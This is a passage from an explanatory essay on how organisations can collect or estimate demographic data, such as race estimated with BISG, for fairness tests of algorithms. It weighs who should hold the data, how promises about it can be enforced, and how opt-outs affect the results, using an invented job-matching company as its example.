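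A few practitioners were not confident that their own organisations would use data collected for fairness tests only for that purpose. They were few, but they knew how their organisations worked and had a professional interest in getting the data.

Practitioners also doubted that their organisations would act on the results. Some had to show that fixing a bias would improve a business target, and the work could end if they couldn't. One researcher said that when they told a policy team that a product worked badly for one group, the team asked why anyone had tested for that. A substantial minority of practitioners had shelved work on groups their organisations did not consider a priority. Better estimates would not have solved this problem, because the practitioners lacked the authority to change the product.

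The interviews can't show how common such problems are. Andrus and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and practices may have changed since 2021.

### Whether to measure at all

Refusing to measure can leave serious harm undiscovered, so distrust of companies is not a sufficient reason to oppose measurement. The UK government blog post *improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023) gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how its pricing model affects different ethnic groups. It can't find out without data on its customers' ethnicity.

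Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which organisations release a system, individuals report blatant discrimination, and the organisation hurriedly changes the system. Subtler discrimination can remain hidden. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US state and local authorities often failed to record patients' race. Until data collection and estimation improved, this obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

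Measurement can also lead to simple remedies. One healthcare practitioner told Andrus and colleagues about a model that predicted that people who spoke English as a second language would have worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Investigators found that part of the problem was a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish. The organisation might never have noticed this if it had discarded its data on patients' language.

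The known harms also support measuring disparities. Estimated race helped researchers uncover the large racial disparity in IRS audits, while there is no publicly known case of anyone misusing labels estimated for a fairness test. Such misuse may have gone unnoticed, but people who want to wait until a company has proved itself trustworthy should consider the harm its product may cause in the meantime.

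People may also need less trust if they can verify what a company does. Baier describes trust as an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions, so vigilance and sanctions can sometimes replace trust. For example, the researchers who bought paired advertisements could see that Meta's system changed who saw the ads, whatever Meta's motives were.

Cryptography can also reduce the need for trust. In the scheme that He and colleagues describe, a job seeker gives a third party an answer coded as a number, x. The third party picks a random number, r, keeps x + r and gives x − r to the hiring company. If x is 3 and r is 40, the third party holds 43 and the company holds −37, and neither number alone reveals the answer. Adding the two numbers and halving the total gives 3. Secure computation lets the two organisations use that value in group results without either seeing it.

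The third party received the original answers, so job seekers have to trust it not to keep copies. Outsiders can check a company's estimates against the answers of people who have stated their group, and can sometimes check whether a gap has closed. It is much harder to verify that nobody has used the labels for another purpose, which is the misuse people fear, because an auditor would have to find every copy and use of them. With BISG, the auditor would also need to know whether anyone had recreated the estimates.

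Andrus and Villeneuve also object that a company running its own test chooses the groups, the measure and how large a gap counts as unfair. This would be a problem even if nobody misused the data. The company could choose a definition that its product nearly meets, make a small adjustment and declare the product fair without much improving anyone's experience. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of insurers, who promoted the idea that fairness means each person paying for their own risk, and used it to justify charging some groups more. The choice of measure also matters in Colorado, where the life insurers' alternative test would not detect a gap created by the pricing model itself.

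They also worry that testing for bias can distract from the question of whether anyone should use a system at all. Software that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs would not become acceptable just because it was equally accurate for men and women.

These are good reasons not to let companies choose their measures in private, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. A company that refuses to collect or estimate demographic labels also limits what anyone can call unfair, because nobody can calculate a gap between groups without them. When a company publishes its method, others can challenge it, as academics did when they pointed out that Meta's targets counted impressions rather than people.

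Andrus and Villeneuve also accept some measurement, but they want the people in the data to help decide which categories a test uses and what counts as fair. They point out that interviews and small studies can sometimes reveal unequal treatment without a company having to label all its users.

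## Judging an organisation that asks to hold the data

A data steward is the organisation that holds the data for a fairness test and is responsible for how people use it. The steward can be the company whose product is being tested, a contractor, a charity or a public body. The table compares five possibilities.

| Steward | Who pays it | Who can inspect it | What it can refuse | What happens if it fails |
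|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own separate team | The company | Managers, and regulators with legal powers | Requests from other teams, but not orders from the top | The company may be able to keep the failure quiet |
| A contracted outsider | Usually the company | The company, and anyone else the contract names | Work that the contract doesn't cover | The company can sue or replace it, but the people in the data usually have no contract with it |
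| An independent intermediary | Companies, donors or users | Its auditors and, in some countries, a regulator | Any company's request | Another organisation has to take over the data or delete them |
| A regulator | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | Legislators, courts and public auditors | Companies' requests, but not a new law | It usually keeps the data, and people can't move theirs elsewhere |
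| A body in which affected groups vote | Members, donors or companies | Its members | Any use that members vote down | Members can replace its managers or close it |

### Company teams and contractors

Bogen recommends internal safeguards, including separate teams, reviews of each proposed use of the data and written assessments of privacy risks. These help against carelessness and rogue employees. But the reviewers usually answer to the same executives as the people they review, so if the chief executive wants to misuse the data, they can object but probably can't prevent it.

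A third party can keep the labels away from the company. Wang and colleagues describe three roles it can take: testing the model, giving the company general facts about the data (for example, that race and ZIP code have a correlation of 0.8), or preparing the data for training a fairer model. In the first two roles, the company never needs to see anyone's label.

Osoba and colleagues note that using a third party can also simplify the cryptography, leaving little more than the step that matches the two sets of records. But people then have to trust the third party. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that a breach at an auditor could expose individuals, and proposes giving auditors artificial data instead.

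Contractors also depend on the company for their fees. Meta paid Guidehouse, but a court could settle disputes over access to information. Where no court can do this, a contractor has to choose between pressing for access and keeping its client.

### An independent intermediary

The UK government has explored a more independent arrangement. CDEI's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022) describes a system in which users would give their demographic data once to an organisation of their choice, then decide which companies could use it for tests. This would be like using one account to log in to many websites.

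A year later the government published a full report, CDEI's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*. *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias*, a summary by the same authors, states that no intermediary in the UK offered such a service in 2023. Demand was unclear, and the first organisation to try would take on the risks of handling sensitive data. If one has opened since, it is not well known. The nearest working examples, such as Airbnb's outside partner, each serve a single company.

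An intermediary would also need many members before it was useful. Suppose 2% of adults join, and a company with 50,000 users wants to test its product. About 1,000 of its users would be members, and about 50 of those would belong to a minority that makes up 5% of users. If the product failed 10% of those 50, the margin of error on that rate would be about eight percentage points. Companies have little reason to pay for such imprecise results, but without their fees the intermediary may never grow.

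The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023, shows how the law could make intermediaries safer. As adopted, it requires many of them to register with an authority, to run the service through a separate legal entity and not to use the data for their own purposes. An intermediary that stores data must also have a way for people to retrieve the data if it becomes insolvent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary.

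IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has published a suggestion that an independent body could set common standards for bias tests and perhaps also act as an intermediary. That would give companies a reason to use the body, but someone else would have to check how it handled the data.

### A regulator

A regulator can require companies to take part, as the Washington, D.C. insurance regulator did. But other agencies in the same government may want the data, as happened in the Medicaid case, and legislators can change the law that protects the data.

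One way to limit this risk is to use data the government already has. Bogen suggests that statistics agencies work with research institutes and nonprofits to do this. For example, a company could send its outcomes to a statistics agency, which would match them to its own records and return only each group's error rate. The agency would still learn who used the product, so this would suit a bank better than a dating app.

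### A vote for the people in the data

Andrus and Villeneuve favour giving people collective control of their data through a data cooperative or a data trust. Members of a cooperative pool their data and govern them together, while a trust appoints an independent trustee to manage them. Either could let members reject categories that outsiders impose. When some Indigenous peoples ran their own data collection, for instance, they rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines tribal membership by ancestry.

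The Partnership on AI's *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (McCullough and Villeneuve, 2025) distinguishes four degrees of participation. At the lowest, a company asks selected people for their views and probably never tells them the outcome. At the highest, the people the data describes decide how the test works, with advice from the company. The paper also warns of "participation washing", in which a company uses consultation to manufacture approval. An outsider could check for this by asking for an example of a decision that participants changed or blocked.

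Voting doesn't protect every group equally. If a cooperative has 10,000 members and 300 belong to a religious minority, the other 9,700 could approve a test by religion even though the minority would bear most of the risk. The cooperative could require separate consent from each group's representatives, but they might then block a test that some members of their group wanted.

The British public may not want this kind of control either. In CDEI's survey of imaginary arrangements, people chose arrangements where they alone decided how their data were used 8.2 percentage points more often than those where the company decided. They chose control by a group of ordinary citizens 3.3 points less often than control by the company, and control by independent experts made no clear difference. The survey didn't cover control by representatives of affected groups, who might inspire more confidence.

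Andrus and Villeneuve also acknowledge that poorer people might give up their privacy for payment, and that members' data can reveal things about people who never joined. They doubt that such bodies will form unless outside pressure, such as stronger enforcement of discrimination and privacy law, leads companies to use them.

### What makes a promise binding

Whichever organisation holds the data, its promises are more trustworthy if someone else can enforce them. The Partnership on AI's guidance sets sensible minimum standards. A company should state its purpose, get people's active consent, let them withdraw it, delete every copy after the agreed use and share the results publicly. But the guidance is voluntary, and its minimum standards only require a company to work on reducing any bias it finds. The guidance recommends withdrawing a system whose bias the company can't fix, but this isn't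 one of the minimum standards.

A stated purpose is easier to enforce if it is narrow. A purpose such as "to improve our services" allows almost any use, including advertising, which "to measure error rates by race in our identity check" would rule out. People also need to know about the test before they can object to it. In the part of CDEI's survey about estimation, respondents preferred an organisation that told them privately over one that told nobody.

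Deletion is harder to verify, because copies may remain. Inspectors can examine backups and access logs, and an outside organisation can hold one of the keys needed to read the data and destroy that key after the test. Inspectors can also add invented people to the data, as owners of mailing lists have long done to catch misuse. If one of those people later receives an advertisement aimed at a particular ethnic group, someone has probably used the labels. This wouldn't catch misuse that never reached the invented people.

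A company can make unfavourable results harder to hide by publishing a list of its planned tests, with the groups and measures, before running them. Readers would then notice if a result never appeared. Giving an outside tester the right to publish the results without the company's approval is safer still.

Penalties deter misuse only if someone is likely to discover it. If a misuse earns a company $1 million and carries a $10 million fine, but outsiders discover one misuse in 50, the expected fine is $200,000. The FTC generally can't fine a company the first time it deceives people, but it can fine a company for breaking an earlier settlement. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for a first serious violation.

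Even an enforceable promise may not survive a court order or a change of owner.

| Promise | Effect of a court order | Effect of a new owner |
|---|---|---|
| To use the labels only for fairness tests | Can require the company to hand them over for another purpose | The promise may still cover existing data, but the owner can change the policy for new data |
| To respect consent and opt-outs | Can require disclosure without a person's consent | The same as for the stated purpose |
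| To delete the labels | Can stop future deletions, but can't bring back deleted survey answers | Can stop future deletions and make new estimates |
| Not to transfer the labels in a sale | A bankruptcy judge can sometimes approve the transfer | Can sell them again unless it accepts the same limit |
| To tell people about official demands | Can sometimes forbid this | Can end the practice |
| To publish unfavourable results | Rarely affects this | Can stop publishing, but can't recall what is already public |
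| To pay a penalty | Can reduce or cancel it | May avoid it by buying the company's assets without its debts |

In May 2025, for example, a US judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new conversations until September.

An organisation may handle data differently after a sale, as WhatsApp did. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC warned both companies to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises. Two years later, WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, and gave existing users 30 days to refuse to have their numbers used for advertising.

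If a company goes bankrupt, US law lets a judge approve the sale of its customers' personal information, even when the company had promised never to transfer it. An independent privacy ombudsman first advises the court. Having an outside steward hold the data offers some protection, because the company then doesn't have it to sell.

### What an opt-out costs

Letting people opt out gives them some control, but it can bias a test in the same way as a survey that many people ignore. Let x be the share of a group that leaves and r the failure rate among those who stay. The group's true failure rate must then satisfy

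(1 − x)r ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − x)r + x

The lower limit assumes that the product failed nobody who left, and the upper limit assumes that it failed all of them.

Suppose 2,000 of a product's 100,000 users opt out, 10,000 users belong to a minority, and the product fails 8% of the minority members who stay. If 2% of the minority opted out, the failure rate for the whole minority is between 7.8% and 9.8%, depending on how many of those who left the product would fail. But the company doesn't estimate the race of people who opted out, so it can't tell how many belonged to the minority. If all 2,000 did, 20% of the minority opted out and the range is 6.4% to 26.4%.

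The company can narrow this range with its ordinary performance records, which don't contain group labels. If the product failed 160 of the 2,000 people who opted out, the minority's true failure rate must be between 6.5% and 9.5%, no matter how many of its members opted out. The company should publish the number of opt-outs and compare the product's overall performance for people who opted out and people who stayed.

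Asking people to opt in usually widens the range far more. If only 6% of the group agreed, as in LinkedIn's survey, x would be 94%, and the range would run from 0.5% to 94.5%. The real bias would probably be much smaller than these extremes, but the company would need other evidence to show that.

McCullough and Villeneuve make active consent a minimum standard, even though they accept that it produces smaller samples. Where some communities consent less often, they recommend working with those communities to find out what is wrong with the consent process. Active consent is clearly right for survey answers. For estimates that a company uses only to calculate group results, a prominent notice and an easy opt-out seem a reasonable compromise, provided outsiders can check how the company uses the estimates.

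### Questions for an outsider

The table applies seven questions to Fernhill, an invented company that runs a job-matching app. Fernhill estimates users' race with BISG. One of its subsidiaries holds the group probabilities and another the outcomes, and they use secure computation to calculate the gap in outcomes between groups. Independent cryptographers have examined the design and found no flaws.

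| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What Fernhill can show |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it need to estimate individuals' race? | Reasons why a survey, invented test cases or estimates for whole groups would not work | No published reasons |
| Who could stop the company from misusing the labels? | The owner of every party that holds data or keys, and an example of a request that one of them refused | Fernhill owns both parties |
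| Who can enforce its promises? | A law, contract or court order that names the purpose and the penalty | A privacy policy that Fernhill can rewrite |
| Who has checked what happens to the data? | A report by an inspector who saw the access logs and backups | A review of the cryptography, but not of the logs or backups |
| What happens after a sale, a bankruptcy or an official demand? | A written plan, and the number of past demands | Nothing |
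| Can people leave, and how many have? | An opt-out that works, and the number of people who have used it | An opt-out, but no number |
| Does it publish bad results and fix the problems? | A list of planned tests, every result, and later results that an outsider has checked | Nothing |

Fernhill's cryptography, like LinkedIn's, offers some protection against a curious employee or a thief. But if a recruiter offered to pay for a list of Black candidates, Fernhill's chief executive could order the first subsidiary to attach names to its probabilities and hand them over. The cryptography would not prevent this, and nobody outside the company would know.

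None of this means that Fernhill has misused anything, but an outsider couldn't tell if it had.

Fernhill could improve matters by publishing its planned tests and all their results, and by letting an inspector see its logs. The inspector would also need to look for newly made estimates. Fernhill could also transfer the first subsidiary's role to an outside organisation that it can't dismiss for refusing a request. The cryptography would need little change, because it already works between two parties.
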